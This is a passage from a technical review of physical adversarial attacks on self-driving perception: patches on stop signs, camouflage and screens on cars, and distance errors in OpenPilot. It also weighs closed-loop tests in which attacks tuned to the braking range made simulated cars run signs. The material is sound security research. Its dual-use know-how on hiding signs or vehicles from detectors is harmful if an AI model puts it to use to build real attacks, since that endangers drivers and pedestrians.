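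Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, filmed from much further away. They attacked Faster R-CNN with printed signs whose patterns covered the red area but not the white lettering. In a car park, they set each one beside a real stop sign and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres at 5 to 15 mph. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, the detector found the real sign in every frame. Over three drives with three different patterns, it found the altered sign in one frame out of 1,217.

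This is strong evidence that a printed pattern can hide a sign from a detector throughout a car's approach. The real sign beside it rules out distance, light and a weak detector as explanations. But the patterns covered far more of the sign than a small patch would, and the team had full access to the detector. The team also made less conspicuous patterns but left them out of the drives because they did so badly in indoor photographs.

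Two of the three patterns had hidden the sign in every frame of their drives, but the patterns transferred poorly to other detectors. One of those two was untargeted, meaning that the team optimised it to cause any error rather than a particular wrong label. When Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on their 15 indoor photographs of it, six detected the stop sign in every photograph and the seventh missed it in three. A pattern optimised to make the sign look like a person transferred better, hiding the sign from two of the seven detectors in at least 13 photographs.

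*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) tested smaller patterns, covering 20% to 25% of the sign, in an attack that later researchers call SIB. Patches of this size succeeded in 90% to 97% of digital trials. The team also filmed the sign outdoors from 5 to 25 metres away, at angles of up to 60 degrees, in sun and under cloud, and measured the share of frames in which the attack fooled the detector. With the camera facing the sign directly, the hiding attack on YOLOv3 succeeded in 60% of frames. Without two techniques that the team introduced, training against realistic backgrounds and disturbing the network's inner layers, it succeeded in 31%.

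Averaged over all angles, the attack succeeded more often at long range, in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres compared with 70% at 10 to 15 metres. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the detector's weakness with distant signs. Some of the distant misses would probably have happened without a patch, since YOLOv3 missed an unpatched sign in about a fifth of frames at 20 to 25 metres in Wang and colleagues' later footage. The two teams used different cameras and signs, so subtracting one rate from the other would not reliably isolate the patch's effect.

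Suppose the 60% rate held independently for each of the 31 useful frames that a car gets at 35 mph with hard braking. A tracker that needs four detections in a row would then open a track on only 38% of approaches. That would be a serious failure, but the 60% rate was measured within 25 metres, and the critical range runs from 20 to 45 metres. Other researchers have since re-tested RP2 and SIB in a full driving loop and on commercial cars.

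SIB also transferred better than *ShapeShifter*, at least in some versions. Patches optimised on Faster R-CNN fooled four other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames at a threshold of 0.5, while the range for patches optimised on YOLOv3 was 21% to 72%, even indoors. One of the unseen detectors, SSD, could not detect an ordinary stop sign beyond 15 metres, so the team tested it only on the part of the video within about 12.5 metres to avoid attributing to the patch misses that SSD makes anyway.

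### Optimised patches against plain squares

A patch can lower the detector's confidence just by covering part of the sign, whatever is printed on the patch. An occlusion baseline, a plain patch of the same size, shows how much of the drop comes from covering the sign. The comparison also matters for judging the threat because, as *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out, someone who wants to hide a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, with much less expertise. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow over in the wind.

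D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, compared optimised patches with plain ones on a Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle. They trained two versions of YOLOv5 on images of German traffic signs pasted onto backgrounds from the car's camera. They optimised three patches on the larger version and ran the smaller one, YOLOv5n, on the car. This is only a mild test of whether patches transfer between models, because the two models belong to the same family and had the same training data.

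The patches came from an image generator that started from a peacock, a dog and a bear, a method meant to make them look less like noise. The team tested them against white and black squares in three sizes, at three positions on the sign and at five distances. The car and the sign stood still for 15 seconds in each trial while the detector recorded its stop-sign score. The published figures are the average score over those 15 seconds and over the three positions. For the large patches, the average scores were:

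| Distance | No patch | White square | Black square | Three optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.42 to 0.46 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 to 0.75 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 to 0.90 |

At 0.30 metres, the large optimised patches lowered the score by 0.32 to 0.36 and a white square lowered it by 0.27, so most of the drop came from covering the sign. At 0.60 metres, the black square lowered the score more than any optimised patch did. At 0.90 metres, the optimised patches lowered it by about 0.01 or less, while the white square lowered it by 0.09.

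The pattern matters at close range, most clearly with small patches. At 0.30 metres, small white and black squares left the score unchanged or slightly higher, while small optimised patches lowered it by 0.13 to 0.22. As the patches got larger, simply covering part of the sign accounted for more of the drop, and the optimised pattern had less of an advantage.

Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little in these results. The small white square raised the average score by about 0.02 at the two shortest distances, which is more likely noise than a real effect. The clean score also varied by up to 0.19 between distances, a larger change than any patch caused at 0.45 metres or beyond.

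With a detection threshold of 0.25, none of the 75 average confidence scores for patched signs would count as a miss. The lowest is 0.40, from the large dog patch at 0.38 metres. With a threshold of 0.5, 11 of the 75 would count as misses, all at 0.30 or 0.38 metres. Two of those come from plain squares, and one from an optimised patch is below the threshold by 0.0002, which is less than the rounding in the published figures.

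Even this reading treats the average confidence as if it were the score in a single frame. D'Urso and colleagues report neither miss rates nor a threshold. An average of 0.42 could come from scores spread around 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.10, in which case the detector would miss the sign in 79% of frames at a threshold of 0.5 and in 4% at 0.25. It could also come from a sign that scores 0.84 in half the frames and gets no box in the other half, if frames without a box count as zero. The detector would then miss the sign in half the frames at either threshold. The team doesn't explain how it counted frames without a box. If it left them out, the average wouldn't depend on how often they occurred. Averaging over three positions could also hide one position that worked much better than the other two.

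At 0.30 metres, the large patch filled about 14% of the camera image. A patch covering an entire full-size American stop sign, 30 inches across, would fill that much of the image only if the sign were less than two metres from a camera that sees 60 degrees horizontally and 45 degrees vertically. By the same scaling, the 0.90-metre test corresponds to less than six metres. A car travelling at 35 mph can't stop in time if it first detects the sign at any of these distances.

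The effect of the QCar patches faded with distance, whereas Zhao and colleagues' attacks were more successful at longer distances. These results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Zhao and colleagues counted missed frames, and a distant sign is easier to miss because its unpatched score is closer to the detection threshold. On the QCar, the unpatched sign scored highest at 0.90 metres, so a patch at that distance had to lower the score the most to reach the threshold, and it covered the fewest pixels.

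### Lighting, weather and unseen detectors

In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defenses for Automated and Connected Vehicles*, Zhang (2024) tested a patch in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A simulated car drove towards a patched stop sign for ten frames. Zhang ran YOLOv5 on the images afterwards, so the detector's output had no effect on the driving. In sunshine the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.20, a drop of about 70%. In rain it fell from 0.79 to 0.49, or 38%. Zhang attributes the smaller drop in rain to fog and poorer light obscuring the pattern.

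Zhang's control, a patch of random noise, lowered the score to 0.44 in sunshine and 0.56 in rain, so it accounts for about half of the drop in sunshine and three quarters in rain. The main results also come from a single location, where the sun shone directly on the sign. The adversarial patch lowered the sunny score by 16% when the sun was to the side, and by 7%, only slightly more than the noise patch, when the sun was behind the sign.

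Zhang counted frames without a detection as zero, so the average here also reflects misses. The thesis gives a median score of 0.000 for the patch in sunshine. If that is right, six or seven of the ten frames had no detection. It could not have been eight, because the other two frames would then need scores above 1 to produce the average. The detector would therefore have missed the sign in 60% or 70% of frames and given it an average score well above 0.25 in the rest. The median may be unreliable, however, because several others in the same table repeat the average from the row above.

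The thesis also reproduces the problem that Lu and colleagues raised in 2017. Zhang optimised one patch without varying the view, and it hid the sign completely in a still image. In the simulator, the sign's average score with that patch was 0.40 in sunshine, close to the 0.44 for random noise. The patch optimised with every variation was less effective on the still image but much more effective in the simulator.

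More recent work tries to make one patch effective against many detectors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, introduced AdvAD, which optimises a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. They pasted it digitally onto objects in photographs from the COCO collection and measured mean average precision, or mAP, which is average precision averaged over all object classes. These were the results, in per cent:

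| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| AdvPatch, optimised on YOLOv5 only | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

SSD scored 20 points lower with AdvAD than with a white patch, although SSD was not used to optimise it. The drop was 30 points for YOLOv5 and 16 for Faster R-CNN. The patch therefore transfers to an unseen detector, and training it on two detectors improved on an older patch trained on one. But SSD is only one unseen model, and an old one. The score also covers every class in the dataset, so the drop for stop signs alone could be larger or smaller. Zhu and colleagues also tested the patch on simulated trucks in CARLA and in printed form outdoors, but they show only pictures of those tests and give no success rates.

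### Why the results can't be ranked

It is tempting to line up these numbers and ask which attack is strongest. They don't measure the same thing:

| Study | Reported number | Threshold | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Share of frames without a stop-sign box | 0.1 or 0.8 | None given |
| Chen and colleagues | Share of photographs where a stop sign is not the top result; frame counts in drives | 0.3 | Real sign alongside, in drives |
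| Zhao and colleagues | Share of frames in which the attack works | 0.5 in transfer tests | Original sign |
| D'Urso and colleagues | Mean score over 15 seconds | Not given | Clean sign, plain squares |
| Zhang | Mean score over ten frames, misses as zero | Not given | Clean sign, random noise |
| Zhu and colleagues | mAP over all classes | Not applicable | Plain and noise patches |

The definition of success can change an attack's success rate even within one set of photographs. Chen and colleagues report that their person pattern succeeded in 93% of the 15 indoor photographs, because a stop sign was the detector's top result in only one. But the detector also produced a lower-ranked stop-sign box, scoring at least 0.3, in two of the others. A planner that looks for stop signs would have received those boxes. Counting any such box as a detection lowers the success rate to 80%.

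The confidence threshold matters as much. Chen and colleagues list the top result and its score for every photograph, so readers can recalculate the success rate at other thresholds. Their untargeted pattern succeeds in 73% of photographs at their chosen threshold of 0.3. The rate would be 80% at 0.5, the default in their software, and 87% at 0.8, the threshold Eykholt and colleagues used for Faster R-CNN.

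A drop in mean score is also ambiguous because it can be absolute or relative. Zhang's 70% is a relative drop, equal to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest drop on the QCar was 0.36, or 46% in relative terms. Neither figure shows how many frames the detector missed, and a drop of the same size can mean different things on different detectors.

Average precision can stay the same even when a patch makes a detector miss every stop sign, because it depends only on how the boxes rank by confidence. Suppose every real stop sign in a test set scores 0.9 and every false stop-sign box scores 0.2. If a patch lowers all the real signs to 0.3, they still rank above the false boxes and average precision doesn't change, but a car with a threshold of 0.5 now misses every sign. Average precision can also drop sharply while every real sign still passes the threshold. This happens if the false boxes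 score 0.6 and the real signs fall from 0.9 to 0.55.

A success rate averaged over frames also depends on where the car was when they were recorded. A camera that records at a fixed rate from a slowing car collects more frames per metre as it nears the sign. This weights the average towards the last few metres, so a patch that works only at close range gets a high success rate, even though the car should have started braking before reaching that range.

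## Patch and paint experiments on vehicle detectors

A stop sign is flat and faces the traffic it applies to, so a pattern on its front stays in view for the whole approach. A parked car's surfaces face different ways, so no single surface is visible to every driver. A driver coming up behind sees the boot and rear window, an oncoming driver sees the bonnet, and a driver pulling out of a side street sees the doors. The car's tyres, windows and lights also help a detector recognise it, and an attacker can't easily cover them.

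Attacks on vehicle detectors use either a local patch or full-body camouflage. A patch covers part of one surface and works only when the camera can see that surface. Camouflage covers the whole painted body, so some of the pattern is visible from every side. It shows how much a pattern can affect detection when the attacker can use the entire car.

A vehicle driving straight up behind a parked car sees mostly the rear, which gets larger as it approaches, so its view changes less than this suggests. Hiding the car from everyone is harder for an attacker, because the car has to go undetected from many sides.

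### Screens on a parked car

In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) attached 28- and 32-inch flat screens to a car in an underground car park and moved a camera around it from four metres away. Unlike a printed patch, the screens could change pattern when the camera moved to a new angle. The team had full access to the detector, YOLOv2, which is now very old, and set its threshold at 0.5. They counted a frame as a success if the detector drew no box labelled "car".

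The best result, success in 90% of frames, came from filming only the left side of the car. The team tried six variants from that side, and the other five succeeded in 12% of frames or fewer. Two never succeeded, even though the screen covered the same part of the car. Covering the doors with a screen therefore wasn't enough to hide the car, and the 90% success rate must have been due to the pattern.

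A single fixed pattern on one screen succeeded in 43% of frames when the car was viewed from behind. Adding a second screen on the side raised this to 74%. The best combination of patterns succeeded in 80% of frames over a 90-degree arc from the side to the back. Patterns made for one car model also worked on another in up to 71% of frames, but this is transfer between cars, not between detectors.

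These rates overstate how often a planner would miss the car. Hoory and colleagues noticed that YOLOv2 sometimes labelled the car as a bus or a truck, which would make little difference to collision avoidance. They made new patterns to prevent this and counted a frame as a success only if it had no box labelled car, bus or truck. The best success rate over the 90-degree arc was then 72%. But in many of those frames the detector labelled something as a cake, a boat, a person or a traffic light, and a planner that received a box labelled "person" in its lane would presumably brake.

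The four-metre distance is a bigger limitation, because even with hard braking and no delay, a vehicle can stop in that space only from about 15 mph or less. The team's example of a parked car that might use the attack was one being hidden from a drone, a case where stopping distance doesn't matter.

### Camouflage over the whole body

Early camouflage methods included CAMOU and DAS. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* that this work had gone no further than simulators and toy cars. Later methods, including FCA, DTA, ACTIVE and RAUCA, produced patterns that follow the car's shape more closely and are less affected by shadows and weather.

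Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, compared five of these methods with a new one of their own. They applied each pattern to the same simulated Audi in CARLA and took images from all around it, at eight camera angles from level with the car to 60 degrees above it. The detector was YOLOv3, which the team also used to optimise their pattern. The table gives its average precision for the car, in per cent:

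| Paint | Level | 5° above | 30° above | Average of eight angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 90.2 |
| DAS (2021) | 93.4 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 86.8 |
| FCA (2022) | 93.4 | 73.5 | 39.8 | 52.6 |
| DTA (2022) | 76.8 | 64.1 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 65.2 | 66.3 | 19.3 | 32.2 |
| RAUCA (2024) | 38.7 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| Liang and colleagues (2025) | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

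The last column makes the attacks look stronger than they would be on a road. A windscreen camera 1.4 metres above the ground looks down on the middle of a car's body at less than 4 degrees from 10 metres away and less than 2 degrees from 20 metres. At those angles, the detector's average precision against ACTIVE was about 65%, twice its overall average. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the tyres, which have no camouflage and are easy to see from a low angle but not from above.

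The newest camouflage, the researchers' own, still lowered the figure to 12.5% with the camera level, so it would be a serious threat at road height if it worked as well on a real car. The comparison has no random pattern as a control, but DAS partly serves as one. It covered the car in an unfamiliar design and barely affected detection, so a strange paint job alone doesn't necessarily hide a car.

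The paper claims an 11-point gain in "attack success rate" over RAUCA, but this number is the difference between two average precisions, 13.2 and 2.2, so it doesn't mean the detector missed 11% more frames.

The pattern also transferred to five detectors that the team had not used to optimise it, reducing their average precision from 90–98% to 6–28%. Those figures average over all eight camera angles, so the effect at road height was probably smaller.

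All the simulated images were taken from 5 to 15 metres away. With hard braking and no delay, a car travelling at about 30 mph can stop within 15 metres. At 35 mph, the critical range for a parked car first detectable at 80 metres is from 80 to 20 metres, so none of these images falls within it.

For their physical test, Liang and colleagues printed the pattern onto 1:24 scale models, including an Audi about 20 centimetres long. The attack was weaker than in simulation, again especially from low angles. Researchers can use a scale model to test whether a pattern survives printing and real light, but not how it would look on the large, reflective panels of a full-size car.

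*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) instead tries to make the camouflage less noticeable to people by restyling a photographed car to blend in with its surroundings. The paper reports that its designs transfer to unseen detectors and to the physical world. It also acknowledges that the method does not explicitly model the car's three-dimensional shape, its materials or changes in viewpoint, all of which make a car harder to hide than a sign.

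### Patched cars seen from above

Du and colleagues laid a printed patch, about the size of a large poster, on the roofs of three full-size cars and filmed them from above. They filmed at a side street from a building at a height of 40 metres, and at a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The detector was a version of YOLOv3 that they had trained on overhead pictures of cars.

They measured the objectness score, the part of the detector's output that estimates whether a box contains an object at all, and reported it as a ratio:

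$$\text{OSR} = \frac{\text{mean score over frames with the patch}}{\text{mean score over frames without it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the patch made no difference, and 0.5 means it halved the average score. In the car park, the ratio was 0.21 for a blue car in the shade, 0.51 for a grey car in the sun and 0.75 for a white car in the sun. On the side street, roof patches gave ratios of 0.20 to 0.34. Patterned strips on the ground around the car gave 0.43 for the grey car and 0.75 for the white one.

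*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats these numbers. Its table of physical results credits Du and colleagues and contains the same ratios and frame totals. The range of 0.20 to 0.75 is therefore a single set of measurements from 2021, which the 2026 paper does not independently replicate.

A ratio can't show whether the detector missed the car unless the clean score and the threshold are also known. If the clean score is 0.9, the three car-park ratios correspond to average patched scores of 0.19, 0.46 and 0.67. Only the white car's average would pass a threshold of 0.5, but the grey car's would also pass if the threshold were 0.25. Du and colleagues also plotted, at every threshold, a more useful measure for this purpose, which is the share of frames in which the detector found the patched car divided by the share in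 which it found the unpatched one.

The car-park results also lack a printed control. When the team added patches to car-park images digitally, a random pattern lowered the score by 51% on average and an optimised one by 88%. The printed, optimised patches lowered the grey and white cars' scores by 49% and 25%, less than the digital random pattern did, so covering the roof with any pattern might account for the whole drop. The side-street results are better evidence that the optimised pattern has an effect, because a random pattern lowered the score by 29% digitally and the printed roof patches lowered it by 66% to 80%.

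Woo and Lee's new digital tests on the side-street images show how poorly a confidence drop can predict detection performance. A random roof patch lowered the confidence score by 29% and cut mean average precision from 56% to 20%. One optimised roof patch lowered the score by 73% and left mean average precision at 6.0%. Another, optimised with simulated weather, lowered the score by only 54% but left mean average precision at 4.1%. Woo and Lee describe the two measures as consistent, which is fair when comparing random patches with optimised ones. But of the two optimised patches, the one with the smaller confidence drop did more damage to detection.

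The aerial tests are good evidence that a printed pattern on a real car, outdoors and tens of metres away, can lower a detector's score, but they provide little evidence about cameras on road vehicles. Such a camera sits at about the height of an ordinary car's roof, so it would see a roof patch edge-on, if at all. A car filmed from a fixed height also stays about the same size in the image, whereas a parked car appears larger as a vehicle approaches it. Overhead detection is also a different task. In the simulated tests, a detector trained on everyday photographs had an average precision of only 45% on the Audi in ordinary paint when viewed from 60 degrees above.

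### A detected car in the wrong place

A vehicle can also hit a car that it has detected, if it places the car too far away. OpenPilot uses a neural network called Supercombo, which estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead directly from camera images. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, digitally altered the part of each image that contained the lead vehicle in recorded driving videos. They then measured how far the estimate moved, in metres. Positive numbers mean that the network placed the vehicle too far away:

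| Alteration | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FGSM | 18.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| CAP-Attack | 29.6 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Auto-PGD | 34.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

The last three rows are optimised attacks. Random noise had almost no effect, so the errors came from the optimisation, not from degrading the image in general. The errors were largest at close range, probably because the altered area fills more of the image.

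Such errors could cause a crash even when the network detects the parked car throughout. Suppose a car approaches a parked car at 35 mph, and its planner brakes gently, at 3.4 m/s², once it estimates that 36 metres remain. Assume that the error is always the Auto-PGD average for the car's current distance range. With an error of 8.4 metres, braking starts when the parked car is about 28 metres away. At 20 metres the car has slowed to 31 mph, but the error rises to 34.5 metres and the planner now estimates that more than 54 metres remain. It needs only 28 metres to stop gently from that speed, so it releases the brakes. Its estimate never falls below 34.5 metres, so it doesn't brake again, and the car hits the parked car at 31 mph unless a driver or another safety system intervenes.

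This is close to a worst case. The team had full access to the network and could alter every frame separately, which a printed patch can't do. The test used recorded video, so a wrong estimate couldn't change how the vehicle moved or what its camera saw next.

The same study tested the attacks on a YOLOv8 stop-sign detector, where they ranked differently. The detector found only 63% of signs under random noise, which had hardly affected distance estimates. It still found 89% under Auto-PGD, the strongest attack on distance estimates. An attack's strength against one task is therefore a poor guide to its strength against another, even within one study.

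Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested defences, and those that helped most at close range had serious drawbacks. Randomly resizing and padding the image reduced the 34.5-metre error to 5.0 metres, but made vehicles beyond 60 metres appear about 21 metres closer than they were. Retraining the network on a mixture of attacks reduced the close-range error to 5.8 metres. However, when vehicles 60 to 80 metres away had random noise on them, the retrained network underestimated their distance by 43 metres, which could cause unnecessary braking. Repairing the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, reduced the error to 5.0 metres but took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 35 mph travels 16 to 31 metres.

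For adaptive cruise control, distance errors may matter more than drops in detection confidence. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, argue that lowering the probability of detecting a lead vehicle doesn't necessarily make the planner accelerate dangerously. To cause dangerous acceleration, an attacker has to change the lead vehicle's estimated distance and speed.

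### Tests with a moving vehicle

Zhou and colleagues designed an attack to make OpenPilot collide with the car ahead, and tested it with a real vehicle, recorded driving data and a simulator. In four high-risk driving scenarios, it succeeded every time when no driver or safety system could intervene, and 82.6% of the time when they could. The team used a malicious software update, not a printed patch, to change the camera images before the neural network received them. An attacker with only a printer couldn't do this.

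Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, used a simulator to imitate a patch on the rear of the car ahead. They added errors of 10, 15 or 38 metres directly to OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to that car, without altering the image. They acknowledge that only some patches cause errors like these, so their tests show the consequences of a successful attack, not its likelihood. The lead cars were all moving at first, although one braked to a stop. OpenPilot also braked late in some runs with no attack, so a collision in such a test isn't necessarily caused by the simulated patch.

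In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker's car drove in front of a self-driving car and displayed patterns on a patch, which steered the self-driving car towards a different destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes. The attack needs the target to keep driving normally behind a visible, moving car, so it has little bearing on whether a vehicle would fail to detect a parked one.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a vehicle drove itself towards a full-size parked car with a printed patch on it. There doesn't even seem to be a parked-car equivalent of the 2018 drives in which a camera approached an altered stop sign from 60 metres away. The evidence that a patch could make a vehicle hit a parked car is therefore weaker than the evidence about stop signs. It consists of close-range tests with screens, camouflage on simulated and toy cars, and distance errors that researchers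 introduced through software.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. For an approach at 35 mph, it would need to record every frame from about 80 metres behind the parked car down to 20 metres, first with no patch, then with a plain poster, and then with an optimised patch of the same size. The runs with no patch would matter as much as the others, because production vehicles sometimes hit stopped vehicles that have no patch on them.

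## Closed-loop tests in simulators and on small vehicles

In most of the experiments so far, researchers ran a detector on recorded footage, so a missed sign couldn't change how the car moved. In a closed-loop test, the driving system's decisions move the vehicle, so an early detection leads to earlier braking, a slower approach and more frames of the sign. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, treats tests on recorded data as insufficient on their own. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) used both methods to test an appearing attack with patterned T-shirts. It first ignored the steering and brakes and counted how often a simulated car's detector mistook pedestrians for stop signs, then checked whether the car stopped completely.

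### Five attacks and no missed stops

In 2023, Wang and colleagues pointed out that researchers had published many attacks on stop-sign detectors without testing whether any would make a whole driving system run a stop sign. They tested five pairs of attack and detector: RP2 on YOLOv2, SIB on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and FTE, an attack from 2022, on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5.

The team had no source code for any of the attacks, so they rebuilt RP2 and FTE. For SIB, they printed sign images that its creators had shared. The rebuilt RP2 hid the sign in 61.0% of outdoor frames within 30 feet, close to the original 63.5%. SIB did much worse on Faster R-CNN than its creators had reported, perhaps because the team used a different trained copy of the detector.

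Researchers put full-size printed signs beside a real road and filmed them with a phone along the driving direction, in nine stretches. Each detection rate comes from at least 400 frames. In earlier studies, the camera often moved straight towards the sign, which a car in its lane doesn't do.

The next stage took place in SVL, a driving simulator. The simulator supplied the sign's true position in every frame, in place of running a detector on simulated images, and the team's software randomly deleted that position at the rate the detector had missed the filmed sign at that distance. The remaining positions went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and OpenPilot's speed controller. The loop was closed because braking changed the car's distance from the sign, which changed the miss rate.

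The car made ten runs at each speed, from 25 to 35 mph. In the settings where it reliably stopped for an unpatched sign, it also stopped for every patched sign, even though the reported attack success rate was as high as 71%.

That 71% is less impressive than it sounds. The success rate is the average share of missed frames over the nine stretches, including frames in which the detector would have missed the sign anyway. Averaging the unpatched footage in the same way shows how much each patch added:

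| Attack and detector | Patched sign missed | Unpatched sign missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| SIB on YOLOv3 | 53% | 44% | 9 points |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53% | 44% | 9 points |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41% | 26% | 15 points |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5% | 0% | 5 points |

Most of RP2's apparent success came at distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 never detected the stop sign even without the patch. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the unpatched one.

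Wang and colleagues found that the tracker always began tracking the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². Between 20 and 15 metres from the sign, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames. The car gets seven frames in that stretch at 20 frames a second. Apollo opens a track after four detections in a row, so those seven frames alone would open one on 86% of approaches if misses were independent.

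### The same attacks fitted to the critical range

The team then built SysAdv, which adapts existing attacks to a moving car. It weights each size of the sign in the image by how often a moving car's camera would see it, and it concentrates the attack on the critical range.

Across six combinations of attack, detector and speed, the first change alone raised the violation rate from 0% to an average of 20%, and the second alone raised it to 28%. Together they raised it by about 70 percentage points. The overall attack success rate barely reflected this increase. With only the first change, RP2's success rate on YOLOv2 rose from 71.2% to 74.2%, while violations at 25 mph rose from none in ten runs to nine in ten.

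The filmed results for FTE on YOLOv5 show where the improvement came from. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign:

| Distance | Unpatched | Original FTE | FTE with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 8.8% | 16.5% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
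| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To stop at the line, the car has to start braking hard about 10 metres away at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. In the stretch just before that point, the sign is as large in the image as it gets while the car can still stop in time. At those three speeds, the SysAdv patch made YOLOv5 miss 4.3%, 47.2% and 93.4% of frames in that stretch, and the car ran the sign in 0%, 80% and 100% of runs. A faster car was easier to attack because it had to detect the sign from further away, where the patch worked better. A version of the patch designed for 25 mph made the car run the sign in only one of ten tests.

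The track-formation formula given earlier comes close to some of these results. At 30 mph the car gets seven frames between 20 and 15 metres. If YOLOv5 detects the sign in 52.8% of them and the tracker needs four hits in a row, the formula predicts that no track forms on 81% of approaches, close to the 80% violation rate. For FTE on YOLOv3 at 25 mph, it gives 57%, compared with four violations in ten runs. But it fails for YOLOv2 at 25 mph, where it predicts that the car would run an unpatched sign on about 39% of approaches and the team reports no such violations. The simulated tracker or planner may have tolerated more missed detections than the four-in-a-row rule does.

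### Gentler braking and clustered misses

The finding that the original attacks caused no violations holds only when the car brakes hard. Wang and colleagues also tested the original FTE patch on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with braking set to 3.4 m/s². The car then ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware.AI's. The rate was about 40% with the third tracker, which keeps an unmatched track for 40 frames, judging from the reported 18% average across all six combinations of tracker and braking rate. At 6.0 m/s², the rate was zero with every tracker. The SysAdv version's violation rate averaged about 98% across the same six combinations.

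These figures don't show which tracker is safest, because with ten runs each, two and five violations could easily come from the same underlying rate. The small sample also limits the main result, since zero violations in ten runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

The gentle-braking results also seem inconsistent with the team's own footage. At 3.4 m/s², a car needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, but YOLOv5 never detected the original FTE sign beyond 35 metres. A car that braked no harder than that should have run the sign every time. It stopped in at least half the runs, so it must sometimes have braked harder than the 3.4 m/s² setting.

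The unpatched sign would also have been a problem at that limit. YOLOv5 detected it in only 25% of frames between 40 and 35 metres and in none beyond 40, so the tracker had less than a 1% chance of four detections in a row before the 36-metre point. The team doesn't report unpatched runs with gentle braking, so the share of violations that the patch caused is unknown.

Deleting detections at random also ignores the fact that real misses cluster. If the correlation between frames is 0.8, as in the earlier calculations, the SysAdv patch at 30 mph still leaves an overall detection rate of 52.8%, but the detections come in runs. The chance of a track forming within seven frames then rises from 19% to about 50%, and the expected violation rate falls from 81% to about 50%. Clustering would affect the 35 mph result much less, because the patch left so few detections to cluster. Clustered misses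 could also make the original attacks more dangerous by breaking established tracks.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations: they had full access to the detectors, and they didn't test a real driving system on a road.

The SysAdv tests also included a pedestrian in a patterned T-shirt, and the older attack did cause failures there. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the SysAdv version. With the original pattern and YOLOv2, it hit the pedestrian in every run at 30 and 35 mph. The results include no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so it isn't clear how many of these collisions the pattern caused. Still, the claim that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole system applies only to stop signs, and only with hard braking.

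### Patches that work only near or only far

The SysAdv patches worked best at a distance in Wang and colleagues' footage. *AdROD* tested a printed SysAdv patch outdoors in 2026 and found roughly the opposite:

| Test | Further away | Closer | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, YOLOv5 | 93–100% missed at 20–45 m | 4–47% missed at 10–20 m | 0% missed at 5–10 m, 16.5% at 4–5 m |
| *AdROD*, small YOLO model | No effect at 12–20 m | 78% success at 8–12 m | 100% success at 4–8 m, 46% at 1–4 m |

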